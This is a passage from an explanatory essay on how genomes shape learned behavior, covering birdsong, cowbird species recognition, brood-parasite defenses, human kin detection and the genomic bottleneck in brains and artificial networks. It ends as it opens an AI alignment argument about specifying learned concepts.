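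This lets a single, slightly late signal improve one syllable without changing the others. *A synaptic locus of song learning* (Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea, tracing the learning to particular connections between cortex-like regions and the basal ganglia. Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia temporarily sped up young birds' learning and had lasting effects on their songs.

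When an adult bird hears its song distorted, some neurons in a region near the auditory areas become more active and reduce the activity of dopamine neurons. But Kasdin and colleagues note that nobody knows how the brain stores the memorized song or compares a new syllable with it.

Dopamine also has a role after a bird has learned its song. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that as the song matures, a burst of dopamine comes to mark the start of a song sequence. When they suppressed this burst in adults, the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated.

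### Singing to a female

A male zebra finch sings alone to practice and sings to a female to court her. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in Area X of adult males in both settings while distorting a syllable in some renditions (*Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*). Their error score was the difference in dopamine between undistorted and distorted syllables, in standardized units. It averaged 7.4 when males sang alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female.

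During courtship, the males' dopamine responded to the female instead. When she called while a male was singing, dopamine in Area X rose by 4.5 units on average, compared with 1.9 when she called while he was silent. Recorded calls, knocks and the distorting sound had no reliable effect. Thirsty males also became less interested in water while courting, and their dopamine responded less to a light that signaled water.

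The same dopamine pathway can therefore evaluate singing by at least two standards, a remembered song and a female's response. The male's situation determines which has more influence.

### A built-in score for a learned song

A songbird's genome provides a bias toward memorizing certain sounds, a period in which to memorize them, and circuits that compare the bird's voice with the memory and reinforce improvements. The bird learns the song itself from a tutor, so a male can use the same circuits to learn either his father's song or a foster father's.

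The sensitive period depends partly on experience, as it does in imprinting. A zebra finch that has had no tutor can still learn from one at an age when other males have stopped copying. This makes a bird less likely to grow up without a song to copy.

Learning the details of a song makes sense if the best song varies from place to place, as plumage varies from one mother hen to another. Chopoorian and colleagues discuss the proposal that young birds prefer local songs because those songs have done best in competition between local males. They cite a correlation between sharing songs with neighbors and mating success.

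But practice cannot correct a faulty model. Fehér and colleagues note that young zebra finches readily imitate isolates even when normal adults are present. A male that perfects an isolate's song has matched his model, faults included. The innate bias corrects some of the faults, but the experiment with successive pupils suggests that a full correction takes generations.

Because regent honeyeaters learn their song, researchers have had to teach it to captive birds of this critically endangered Australian species. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* reports that only two males in a zoo population, both from the wild, sang the song typical of wild birds in the Blue Mountains. No young males learned it in the first year of teaching, whether they heard recordings or lived in a large group with a tutor. After the researchers changed how they housed and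 taught the birds, 32 males, or 42% of those in the zoo population, came to sing it.

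## How birds and humans recognize their own species and kin

A young songbird can usually learn from the adults that raise it because they belong to its own species. Cowbirds can't, because they are *brood parasites*, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the *hosts* to raise the chicks. If a young cowbird became attached to its foster parents' species, as a chick does to a hen, it might grow up to court that species instead of its own.

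An innate disposition toward an animal's own species or siblings has to depend on a proxy cue, because no single color, shape or sound defines a species and nothing visible marks a sibling. What an animal can safely learn depends on which other animals might be in the nest.

### A password for cowbirds

In 2001 Mark Hauber and two colleagues proposed the *password hypothesis*. They suggested that a young cowbird recognizes one signal of its species without learning it, and then learns the other features of any bird that gives this signal. They thought the signal was probably the chatter call, which female cowbirds make all year. The call sounds much the same everywhere, and cowbirds develop it even if they have never heard another cowbird.

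Very young cowbirds respond to their species' chatter call. In *Preferential Begging Responses of Shiny Cowbirds to the Conspecific Chatter Call*, Crudele, Reboreda and Fiorini (2022) took six-day-old chicks from nests in Argentina and played each one three recordings. The table shows how many opened their beaks to beg. The saffron finch is a local species that does not raise cowbirds.

| Chick | Cowbird chatter | Host's call | Saffron finch's call |
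|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny cowbird raised by mockingbirds | 32 of 42 | 3 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Shiny cowbird raised by wrens | 17 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Mockingbird | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Wren | 4 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

Adult mockingbirds bring food silently, so their chicks and the cowbirds beside them have no reason to beg at a mockingbird's call. Wrens call when they arrive, and cowbirds in wren nests begged at that call about as often as the wren chicks did, probably because they had learned to. The response to female cowbirds' chatter is harder to explain by learning, but a chick might have heard it near the nest. Chatter also resembles a cowbird's own begging call, so the chick could be comparing the chatter with its own voice. Begging at a sound does not show that the sound starts any further learning.

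Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*, tested whether hearing cowbird chatter helps young cowbirds learn a song. They raised male brown-headed cowbirds by hand, away from adult birds, and played them a canary's song for an hour a day. Three of the males heard cowbird chatter after the song, and four others heard a dove's coo. They chose a canary's song because a cowbird raised alone already sings something like its own species' song, which would have made copying of cowbird song hard to detect. After 30 days, the males that had heard chatter sang more like the canary than the others did.

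The result was barely statistically significant, and even the better copies were not close matches. Female cowbirds don't sing, so Louder and colleagues tested them by measuring gene activity in a part of the brain that processes sound. They played eight young females two canary songs, one followed by chatter and the other by a coo, and took the measurements two weeks later. Four genes that become less active as a song grows familiar were less active when the females heard the song that had been paired with chatter than when they heard the other. The females were too young to test which song they preferred, so this is only indirect evidence of learning.

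The best test used sight as well as sound. In *Imprinting in an interspecific brood parasitic bird*, Crudele, Reboreda and Fiorini (2023) showed stuffed birds to juvenile shiny cowbirds while playing calls. One group saw each stuffed bird with its own species' call. The other group saw them with the calls swapped, so that the cowbird's chatter accompanied a bird of another species. Both groups later chose whichever stuffed bird had come with the chatter. If cowbirds had an innate picture of a cowbird, the second group should have chosen the stuffed cowbird instead.

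The animal behaviorist David White told Inside Science that he had doubted the hypothesis when Hauber first proposed it, but that the song study and his own work on chatter had changed his mind.

Cowbirds may not rely on chatter alone. Hauber and Paul Sherman had earlier altered the color of young cowbirds' plumage and found evidence that the birds use their own appearance to decide which birds to join. The two explanations are compatible, since a cowbird could learn from both its own feathers and a chattering female. It has time for both, as young shiny cowbirds stay in their foster parents' territory until they are 35 to 39 days old, according to radio tracking by Crudele (2023) in *Comportamiento de pichones y juveniles de Tordo Renegrido Molothrus bonariensis (icterinae, aves)*.

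Birds raised by their own parents can also use a familiar call to learn what a new sound means. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Nestling birds learn socially to eavesdrop on heterospecific alarm calls*, played two unfamiliar songs to 95 broods of Daurian redstarts. They paired one song with redstart alarm calls six times in a single day and played the other alone. The next day, the nestlings tended to fall silent and crouch when they heard the first song, but not the second. The nestlings could see little from inside their nest holes, so hearing the alarm calls with the song was enough to teach them that it meant danger.

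### Why hosts learn their eggs but not their chicks

Hosts of brood parasites must avoid treating a parasite as one of their own. *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows* calls rejecting foreign eggs the most common defense and reports that at least 60% of cuckoo eggs mimic those of one or more hosts. Yet birds that throw out a slightly odd egg will often feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size.

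In *Nature* in 1993, the Israeli biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation for why hosts of the common cuckoo don't learn to recognize their own chicks. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, so a host whose first nest contains a cuckoo sees only the cuckoo chick. If the host learned what its young look like from that brood, it would reject its own chicks from then on.

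A simplified version of the argument shows how costly this is. Suppose that cuckoos take over 20% of nests. A pair raises four chicks from a nest without a cuckoo and none from a nest with one. If the pair rejects a cuckoo chick, it has time to nest again late in the season and raise one chick. A pair that accepts every chick then averages

0.8 × 4 = 3.2 chicks per season.

A pair that learns from its first brood has an 80% chance of learning correctly. In later seasons it averages

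0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 chicks.

But if its first brood was a cuckoo, it raises none of its own chicks in any later season. The average for all learners is therefore

0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.72 chicks.

Learning makes most pairs slightly better off, but it ruins the rest, and the average falls by about half a chick per season.

One might expect learning to pay if cuckoos were more common, but in this model it doesn't. Let *p* be the share of nests with a cuckoo, *V* the value of a normal brood, and *B* the benefit of rejecting a cuckoo chick. Learning wins when

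(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*)*V* + *pB*] > (1 − *p*)*V*,

which simplifies to *B* > *V*. A host would have to gain more by rejecting a cuckoo than by raising an entire brood, however common cuckoos are. This is very unlikely, because by the time a cuckoo chick hatches the host has lost most of its season.

Eggs are different because the host can see its own beside the cuckoo's. A female cuckoo usually removes one egg and lays one in its place. A host that learned from such a clutch would accept both kinds of egg in future, but it would not reject its own. Suppose that throwing out a cuckoo egg saves three chicks. Hosts whose first clutch was normal then average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 chicks in later seasons, and those whose first clutch contained a cuckoo egg still average 3.2. Together they average

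0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 3.68 chicks,

which is better than the 3.2 of a pair that accepts everything.

The argument depends on a host learning once and never correcting itself. A host that kept learning from later broods would lose less. The argument also applies only to parasites that kill the host's young. Cowbird chicks often grow up beside some of the host's chicks, so a host that learned from a mixed brood would still recognize its own. Hosts may also accept cuckoo chicks because they already throw out most cuckoo eggs, so few cuckoos hatch and there is little selection for a second defense.

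### A begging call learned in the egg

Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, and one of them, the superb fairy-wren of Australia, seems to learn to recognize its young without the risk that Lotem described. Late in incubation, the mother calls to her eggs from inside the nest. Common, Yelimlieş and colleagues (2025), in *The ‘seet’ danger call*, summarize earlier work showing that the embryos learn one element of her call and use it to beg for food once they hatch. When researchers move eggs to another nest, the chicks beg with the foster mother's element, so they do not inherit it.

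The parents use this call to decide whether to feed a brood or abandon it, according to *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* (Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues, 2013). Researchers describe both this call and the cowbird's chatter as passwords, but every cowbird has the same innate chatter, while each fairy-wren family has its own learned call. A cuckoo embryo also hears the mother, but it has less time to learn from her because it hatches a few days sooner than the wrens.

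The mother supplies the call herself instead of learning it from her chicks, so a cuckoo in her first nest cannot teach her the wrong one.

The defense isn't perfect, because a cuckoo chick can produce a convincing call for its host species. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, which usually grow up in fairy-wren nests, already beg much as fairy-wrens do. When researchers moved such chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the chicks changed their calls to match those of young thornbills. To detect a cuckoo, the parents would have to notice that its call lacks the details of their own family's call.

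### An alarm call that many species share

Hosts do better still if they stop a cuckoo from laying. A superb fairy-wren that sees a cuckoo near its nest makes a whining call, and other birds rush over to mob the intruder. *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues, 2025) compared the calls that 26 host species make at brood parasites with those they make at predators on the ground. In 21 of them, the call at parasites was a similar whine and clearly differed from the ordinary alarm call. These species last had a common ancestor about 53 million years ago. The feature that best separated the two kinds of call has evolved less than a fifth as fast in whines as in ordinary alarm calls.

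The researchers placed model animals near the nests of two Australian bird species for five minutes at a time. Groups of fairy-wrens whined 459 times on average at a cuckoo, but no more than 51 times at a snake, a falcon, a currawong (a bird that preys on nests) or a harmless honeyeater. White-browed scrubwrens whined 214 times at a cuckoo and no more than 8 times at any other model.

Earlier experiments showed that fairy-wrens have to learn when to whine. Birds with no experience of cuckoos did not whine at one until they had watched other birds do it. But Feeney and colleagues argue that the response to hearing a whine is innate. They played whines to two host species in Australia and two in China, and the birds came as readily to the whines of a species from the other country, which they could never have met, as to those of their own species.

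A test in North America, where no bird is known to whine, gave less clear results. On yellow warbler territories, other species approached a fairy-wren's whine about as often as the warblers' general alarm call. But the warblers did not respond differently to the whine, their own alarm calls and a harmless thrush's song, so their results were inconclusive.

The evidence suggests that the response to whines is innate but doesn't prove it. All the birds in the study were wild and had surely grown up hearing distress calls, which whines resemble. Those in Australia and China had also heard local whines and could have generalized from them. Fairy-wrens are also the only birds among the 21 species that researchers have shown to learn when to whine.

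The evidence is better for an innate response to a different call, the alarm Oriental tits give when they see a snake. Nestlings that hear it jump out of the nest hole, sometimes before they can fly. They can't see a snake or their parents from inside the hole, so they can't learn to connect the call with the danger. In *Unlearned adaptive responses to heterospecific referential alarm calls in two bird species* (2023), Ha, Lee and colleagues found that varied tit nestlings do the same, and that nestlings of each species also jump out when they hear the other's call. The two lineages separated about 8 million years ago.

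If Feeney and colleagues are right, birds react innately to the sound of whining but learn which animals to whine at. That would make sense, because cuckoos differ between regions, while a harsh, urgent sound can attract help almost anywhere. Birds may also generalize about cuckoos. When Kleindorfer and colleagues played cuckoo songs to fairy-wrens, the birds responded most strongly to the species most likely to parasitize them. But they also reacted more to a cuckoo that does not live in their area than to a familiar, harmless thornbill.

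Whining seems to bring different species together against a common enemy. Of 26 species in areas with many interacting parasites and hosts, 20 whine, compared with 2 of 24 in areas with fewer. Cooperative breeding did not predict whining. This is a correlation, though it remained after the researchers accounted for how closely related the species are.

The yellow warbler is an exception. It makes a "seet" call at cowbirds, and a female that hears it goes back to her nest and sits tightly on her eggs instead of joining an attack. Feeney and colleagues suggest that mobbing may be a poor strategy against cowbirds, which can destroy the clutch of a host that rejects their eggs. Experience matters here too, since Common and colleagues note that yellow warblers use this defense only in populations that have encountered cowbirds.

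Red-winged blackbirds also respond to the seet call. Lawson, Enos and colleagues (2020), in *Heterospecific eavesdropping on an anti-parasitic referential alarm call*, found males present in 41% of trials with the seet call, 46% with cowbird chatter and 3% with a thrush's song. The blackbirds reacted similarly to the calls of blue jays, which rob nests, so they probably take the seet call as a sign of danger to the nest in general, not specifically of cowbirds. Cowbird chatter, which may help young cowbirds find their own species, also warns hosts that a cowbird is near.

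### Growing up together and sexual interest

Humans also need a way to identify siblings, because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. This is now called the *Westermarck effect*. Children who grew up together were usually siblings, so growing up together could serve as a cue for kinship. The tendency to lose interest would be innate, while experience would determine whom it applies to.

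The anthropologist James Frazer objected that no society would need to forbid something nobody wanted to do. Westermarck's supporters can answer that a taboo may express people's disgust at the idea, and that the effect need not work on everyone. But the taboo makes siblings a poor test of the effect, because they may avoid sex with each other only because they have been taught to. Researchers have therefore looked for unrelated people who grew up like siblings.

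On many Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, small groups of children of about the same age used to live together in a children's house from infancy. They were free to marry one another. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and reported in 1971 that only 14 were between members of the same group. None of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

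Whether that number is low depends on how many such marriages chance would produce. If each person chose at random from 400 people, eight of them in their own group, about 2% of marriages, or 55, would have been within groups, four times the actual number. If each person chose from 1,600 people, the expected number would be 14, about the same as the actual number. People often marry someone of a different age, and many kibbutz members met partners during military service, both of which would reduce marriages within groups. Marriage is also an imperfect measure of attraction.

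Stronger evidence comes from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the bride joined the family as an adult. In an early sample of about 300 couples, nearly half of the minor marriages had involved divorce, separation or adultery, compared with about a tenth of the major ones. He later used household registers from the period of Japanese rule to study the histories of more than 14,000 women. Wives in minor marriages had fewer children and divorced more often, especially if they had joined the family before age three.

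Critics pointed out that these families were often poor, that they could treat adopted girls badly, and that the couples had little choice. Any of these might make a marriage unhappy without a Westermarck effect. Wolf replied that adopted girls who married outside the household did not have the same problems, so adoption alone could not be responsible. That the girl's age at adoption mattered also suggests a sensitive period, as in imprinting. The age evidence is not conclusive, since families that adopted infants may have differed in other ways from those that adopted older girls.

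### Which cues people use

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides looked for the cues people use to recognize their siblings. They asked about 600 people how long they had lived with each sibling while growing up, how much they helped that sibling, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with him or her. They also asked about moral attitudes to incest between other people.

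An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen this for an older one, so it has to rely on other cues, such as how long they live together. The answers fit this difference. More years together went with more help and stronger disgust among younger siblings, but made little difference among older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby.

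A taboo that parents teach to all their children would not obviously produce this pattern. The researchers propose that the brain combines the two cues into a single estimate of kinship, which affects both helping and sexual aversion. However, their evidence is correlational and depends on what people remembered and were willing to report. It shows which cues are associated with these feelings, but not whether people would develop them without being taught about family.

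The kibbutz evidence has since become more disputed. In 2009 the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reexamined the earlier studies and interviewed 60 people who had grown up in children's houses. Many remembered being attracted to members of their group, and few described anything like disgust. Shor and Simchai concluded that the pressure to keep a close-knit group together explained the lack of relationships better than innate aversion. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel replied in 2012 with a survey in which people who had lived longer with a kibbutz peer were more disgusted by the thought of sex with that peer and more willing to help them.

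The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because growing up together could weaken attraction on average and still leave many people attracted to someone in their group. This effect would be weaker than the complete aversion that popular accounts of the kibbutz describe, but it would still reduce inbreeding.

Early familiarity does not always work against attraction. Crudele cites research suggesting that people tend to choose partners who resemble their opposite-sex parent, in eye color for instance. Female mice, by contrast, prefer the calls of males from a different strain than their father's. If childhood experience guides human mate choice, people may learn, perhaps from the same family, both whom to avoid and what kind of partner to look for.

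## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A cowbird learning from a chattering female and a chick learning from a hen both start with a simple cue and learn the rest. A fruit fly has much less to learn about courtship. The table compares all the cases, with separate rows for escape and burrowing in mice, and for cowbirds and human siblings.

| Case | What triggers it | What is fixed | What is learned | What connects the two | In an abnormal environment |
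|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtship in fruit flies | A moving fly that smells female | The song, the steps and the attraction to females | When courting is likely to fail | Scents the male already responds to become signs of failure | Males court other males under intense light |
| Escape in mice | A dark shape growing overhead | Running and freezing, and the threshold between them | That a certain shadow is harmless | Learned inhibition of the escape circuit | Mice flee from a disk on a screen |
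| Burrowing in deer mice | No single sensory trigger | The digging movements and the burrow's shape | Nothing known | Nothing known | Mice dig escape tunnels in a laboratory without snakes |
| Taste aversion in rats | Sickness after a new taste | A readiness to connect taste with sickness | Which food to avoid | Sickness reactivates the brain's record of the taste (shown in mice) | Rats avoid a harmless flavor after radiation makes them ill |
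| Fear of snakes in monkeys | A snake and a frightened companion | A readiness to notice snakes or to learn to fear them | The fear | The companion's reaction | Most laboratory-reared monkeys show little fear |
| Imprinting in chicks | A head-like shape or animal-like movement | The approach and the sensitive period | What the mother looks like | Approaching the hen keeps her in view | Chicks become attached to a box or plastic balls |
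| Song in sparrows and finches | An adult's song, heard when young | A preference for certain sounds, a sensitive period and an internal score | The song | The score compares practice with memory | Birds without a tutor sing abnormally |
| Species recognition in cowbirds | The chatter call | The response to the call | What a cowbird looks like | The call marks which bird to learn about | Juveniles choose another species that came with the chatter |
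| Sibling recognition in humans | Growing up together | A loss of sexual interest (disputed) | Who counts as a sibling | Years in the same home | Unrelated children raised together may lose interest in each other |

Most of the failures fall into two kinds. The mice, rats, chicks and cowbirds respond to a proxy cue when the thing it normally accompanies is missing. The monkeys and songbirds lacked an experience that nearly every wild member of their species has.

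### Triggers the senses can detect early

One possible rule is that evolution fixes a response when early sensory signals are enough to identify the trigger. Looming disks fit this rule well. Baier and colleagues also showed deer mice a disk that swept across the ceiling, like a hawk searching for prey, before it grew. Mice of all three species mostly stayed still during the sweep, and the species differed only when the disk grew.

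Smell also suits hardwired behavior because, as Versace and Vallortigara point out, a brain needs few connections to turn an odor into an action. The fly pheromone cVA has similar effects on the smell organs of both sexes, but it makes females more receptive to mating and males more aggressive and less inclined to court. The sexes differ in the central neurons that receive the signal.

Some innate preferences require more processing than recognizing a shape or a smell. Newly hatched chicks prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only after another object touches it. To tell these apart, a chick has to register a short sequence of events.

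Two cases fit the rule badly. The form of burrowing is innate, even though it has no single trigger. Monkeys can probably detect a snake by its scales or shape but still have to learn to fear it. The same kind of cue can also produce opposite responses. A pair of eye-like spots attracts a chick when it is part of a face, but eye-like shapes can make chickens go rigid, as they do when a predator catches them. An early signal makes a fixed response possible, but it doesn't determine whether one evolves or what it will be.

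### Fatal mistakes and missing teachers

Evolution might also fix a response when the first mistake could be fatal or when the animal has no trustworthy teacher. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares two imaginary species, one that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If their adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and can breed sooner. The second can still win if learning makes its adults more capable.

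Mice that flee from a looming disk, tit nestlings that jump out of the nest at a snake alarm call, and hatchling turtles that head for the sea all fit the pattern. The turtle example comes from *Complex computation from developmental priors*. Cowbirds also fit, because learning from their foster parents would teach them to recognize the wrong species as their own.

A male fruit fly's courtship is innate, even though he usually loses only time by courting the wrong partner. He has no parent to show him how to court, but that may not be enough to explain why the behavior is innate, because other fruit fly species without parental care differ in how isolation affects their courtship. *How Social Experience and Environment Impacts Behavioural Plasticity in Drosophila* reports that *D. silvestris* males reared alone cannot court effectively, while *D. paulistorum* males reared alone court more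 than usual and compete better for mates. Isolation may have harmed the *D. silvestris* males in some way other than preventing them from learning to court, since isolated flies of that species often try to escape from a potential mate.

Burrowing also fits badly here. A young mouse could learn from the burrow it grows up in, but Zador notes that deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rats and monkeys are the opposite kind of exception, because they learn what to avoid even though poison and snakebite can kill. A rat can limit the danger by eating only a little of a new food, and a monkey can learn by watching a companion.

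A better version of the rule would be that danger favors a fixed response when an animal has no safe way to learn. I adjusted the rule to fit rats and monkeys, so they do not count as evidence for it.

### Targets that vary

The third candidate is that animals learn when the target varies between individuals, places or generations. This corresponds to low fixity in the model of when learning is advantageous, and it fits the most rows. Hens, safe foods and siblings differ from one animal's life to the next. Zador's example is a fruit-eating animal that could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are.

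The brain's map of space is also partly innate and partly learned. Cells in a rat's hippocampus become active when the rat is in a particular place. They do this the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to form a map is innate, but what the map contains depends on where the pup goes.

Birdsong is a less clear example of variation favoring learning than it seems, because the variation may also be a result of learning. White-crowned sparrows have local dialects to learn, but those dialects exist partly because the sparrows learn their songs. Not all birds need to learn their songs, since the eastern phoebe's is innate.

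Snake fear is the worst fit overall. Monkeys can detect snakes quickly, a bite can be fatal, and snakes have looked much the same for many generations, so all three rules predict an innate fear. The dangerous species vary from place to place, but that hardly explains why wild-reared monkeys also fear toy snakes. Burrowing fits only the rule about variation, assuming the same kind of burrow has suited a species for a long time.

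The rule about variation fits the cases best, but nine cases are a weak test. Researchers chose many of these animals because their behavior was easy to study, and anyone who already knows the cases can think of rules to fit them.

### Five ways a genome can affect learning

A genome can build in a fixed response, such as a mouse's escape, that learning may later suppress. Chen and colleagues say that FruM makes the fly's courtship circuit less flexible but more efficient. Males without FruM can acquire courtship when kept with other flies, but this still depends on *doublesex*, the other sex-determining gene.

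A *bias of attention* affects what an animal learns about. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that newborns have one system that directs them toward faces and another that learns to recognize individuals. In chicks, damage to the IMM impairs the learning of individual features but leaves the early attentional bias intact.

A *bias in what is associated* affects which events an animal connects. For example, a rat that notices both a taste and a light readily links only the taste with sickness. Some birds have a related foraging bias. After finding food in one place, they learn to try a new place more readily than they learn to return to it.

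A *time window* limits when learning happens. *Fantastic beasts and how to study them* puts the zebra finch's window for learning from a tutor at about 25 to 65 days after hatching. Mice also have a window for learning to find the company of other mice rewarding. Natural selection may adjust how long such a window lasts, according to *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*.

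Finally, an *internal score* strengthens some of an animal's actions over others, as when a songbird practices.

One animal can have several of these. A chick has a bias of attention and a time window, and a songbird has both of these and an internal score. For the four that act through learning, the genome doesn't have to specify the particular hen, food or song.

### Why a genome can't list every connection

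Zador argues that a mammal's genome is far too small to describe its brain connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about three-quarters of a gigabyte.

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, for a total of about 10¹⁴. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list would need

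37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Zador rounds this up to "at least six orders of magnitude," or a million, and calls the limit the *genomic bottleneck*.

The argument does not apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, with about 7,000 connections that are largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table with one bit for each possible pair of neurons would take 302², or about 90,000, bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

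The human genome could in principle be larger, since Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times its size. But a human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it favors general wiring rules over details that might not be useful in the next generation.

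### What short rules can build

A wiring rule can be much shorter than a full description of the network it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. More useful rules can depend on the type of cell. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron and the genome sets the chance of a connection from each type to every other, using 8 bits per chance. That takes 8 million bits, just over a thousandth of the human genome's capacity, however many neurons there are of each type.

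*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a similar method based on a few simulated genes. Two tables record how the genes relate to each neuron, and a third records how the genes interact. For 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, the three tables contain 20,100 numbers, compared with a million for a full table of connections.

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares a genome to the compressed information in a computer program that has learned to generate pictures of horses. The program produces a new picture from a few numbers, none of which stands for a leg or an ear. Mitchell and Cheney argue that a genome is not much like a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the building. In an animal, DNA affects which molecules bind to one another and so which genes each cell uses, and the developing cells then build the body. Unlike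 the program, a growing embryo also has to build the machinery that interprets its genome. The comparison explains how a short genome can produce a complex body, but Mitchell and Cheney leave open exactly how the information is stored.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

A large network produced by rules won't necessarily do anything useful. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could, using artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or *weights*. These networks usually start with random weights and learn by adjusting them. The researchers wanted a network that performed well before any training of its own.

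The researchers used a small "genome" network to set the weights of a larger one. Each unit in the larger network had a label made of binary digits. The genome network received the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the larger network briefly on its task, trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the genome network to rebuild the larger one. They ran 500 rounds for image recognition.

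The table shows how well the rebuilt networks recognized images they had not seen. The compression ratio is the number of weights and other adjustable values in the larger network divided by the number in the genome network. A network with random weights scores about 10%.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
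| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color images in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights the genome network had produced, performance fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their overall range. Even with about 3,500-fold compression, a network played the video game BeamRider from the start almost as well as a trained one.

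A simple model illustrates why a good start matters. Suppose that an animal's chance of surviving each period is

1 − *α* × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the share of correct responses and *α* is how dangerous mistakes are. If *α* is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has an 89% chance of surviving 20 periods. One that is right 10% of the time and learns nothing has a 15% chance.

On the color images, the genome network gave compressed networks a head start over ordinary ones but did not make them learn faster. So innate ability and readiness to learn are separable, at least in these networks.

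The evidence that compression preserves generally useful features is mixed. Networks built for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than random networks. But networks built for the color images learned house numbers as quickly as networks that had inherited every weight directly, although the genome network was 92 times smaller. In another task, networks had to make a simulated cheetah run forward. With ordinary networks, the cheetah often tumbled or slid on its back, while with networks compressed 4.9-fold, it ran normally and adapted faster when gravity increased by half. That experiment had only four training runs.

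### How far the simulations go

Shuvaev and colleagues' compression is still far below 600,000-fold. They argue that larger networks should allow more compression, because doubling the number of units adds only one binary digit to each label. However, this sets only a minimum size for the genome network, which may need to be larger to perform well. The model also doesn't count the labels as part of the genome, so in an animal, development would have to give each neuron its identity.

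The method also differs from evolution because what the larger network learns is written directly into its genome. Animals do not pass on learned connections this way. The results show that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. The researchers list a monkey's fear of snakes among the abilities present soon after birth, but evidence from laboratory-reared monkeys suggests that it is not.

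Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, extended the idea to networks made of repeated modules. They trained one module on a memory task, copied it, and had a small network generate the connections between copies. With 80 neurons per module, each new copy adds 80 × 80 = 6,400 connections that would otherwise need direct training, but the small network hardly has to grow. In networks with smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random changes better. The output connections were still trained on the task, so this is evidence for compact wiring rules rather than complete innate behavior.

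*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), another simulation study, reports that networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The grown networks' initial wiring affected their performance more than later learning did. But the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and their connection strengths followed a different pattern from those of the grown networks, which may account for some of the advantage.

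A complex innate behavior may not need much of the genome. Even at 37 bits per connection, a hundredth of the human genome could specify 1.6 million connections. That is a tiny fraction of the brain's connections, but many for a circuit that links one cue to one response. A new behavior can also reuse existing circuits, as the fly's food gift does.

The bottleneck limits how much information a genome can carry, so it rules out a complete list of connections in a large brain, but not a detailed innate behavior. Whether a genome can refer to a concept that the brain has yet to learn is a separate question.

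## Whether a genome can refer to a learned concept

Evolution can wire a mouse's eye to its escape circuit because each type of cell in the eye has the same function in every mouse. It is harder to see how a genome could wire a reaction to the thought of death or a cheating partner, because those thoughts depend on neurons that have no fixed function until a person learns what death or cheating is.

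### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, then an AI alignment researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a genome cannot refer directly to a learned concept. He started with a problem in alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. Suppose designers want an AI to value trees. Training will probably give the AI some concept of a tree, but nobody can tell in advance which parts of its network will hold the concept, or in what form. So before training, the designers can't write a program that will later read the network's activity and count the trees the AI believes exist.

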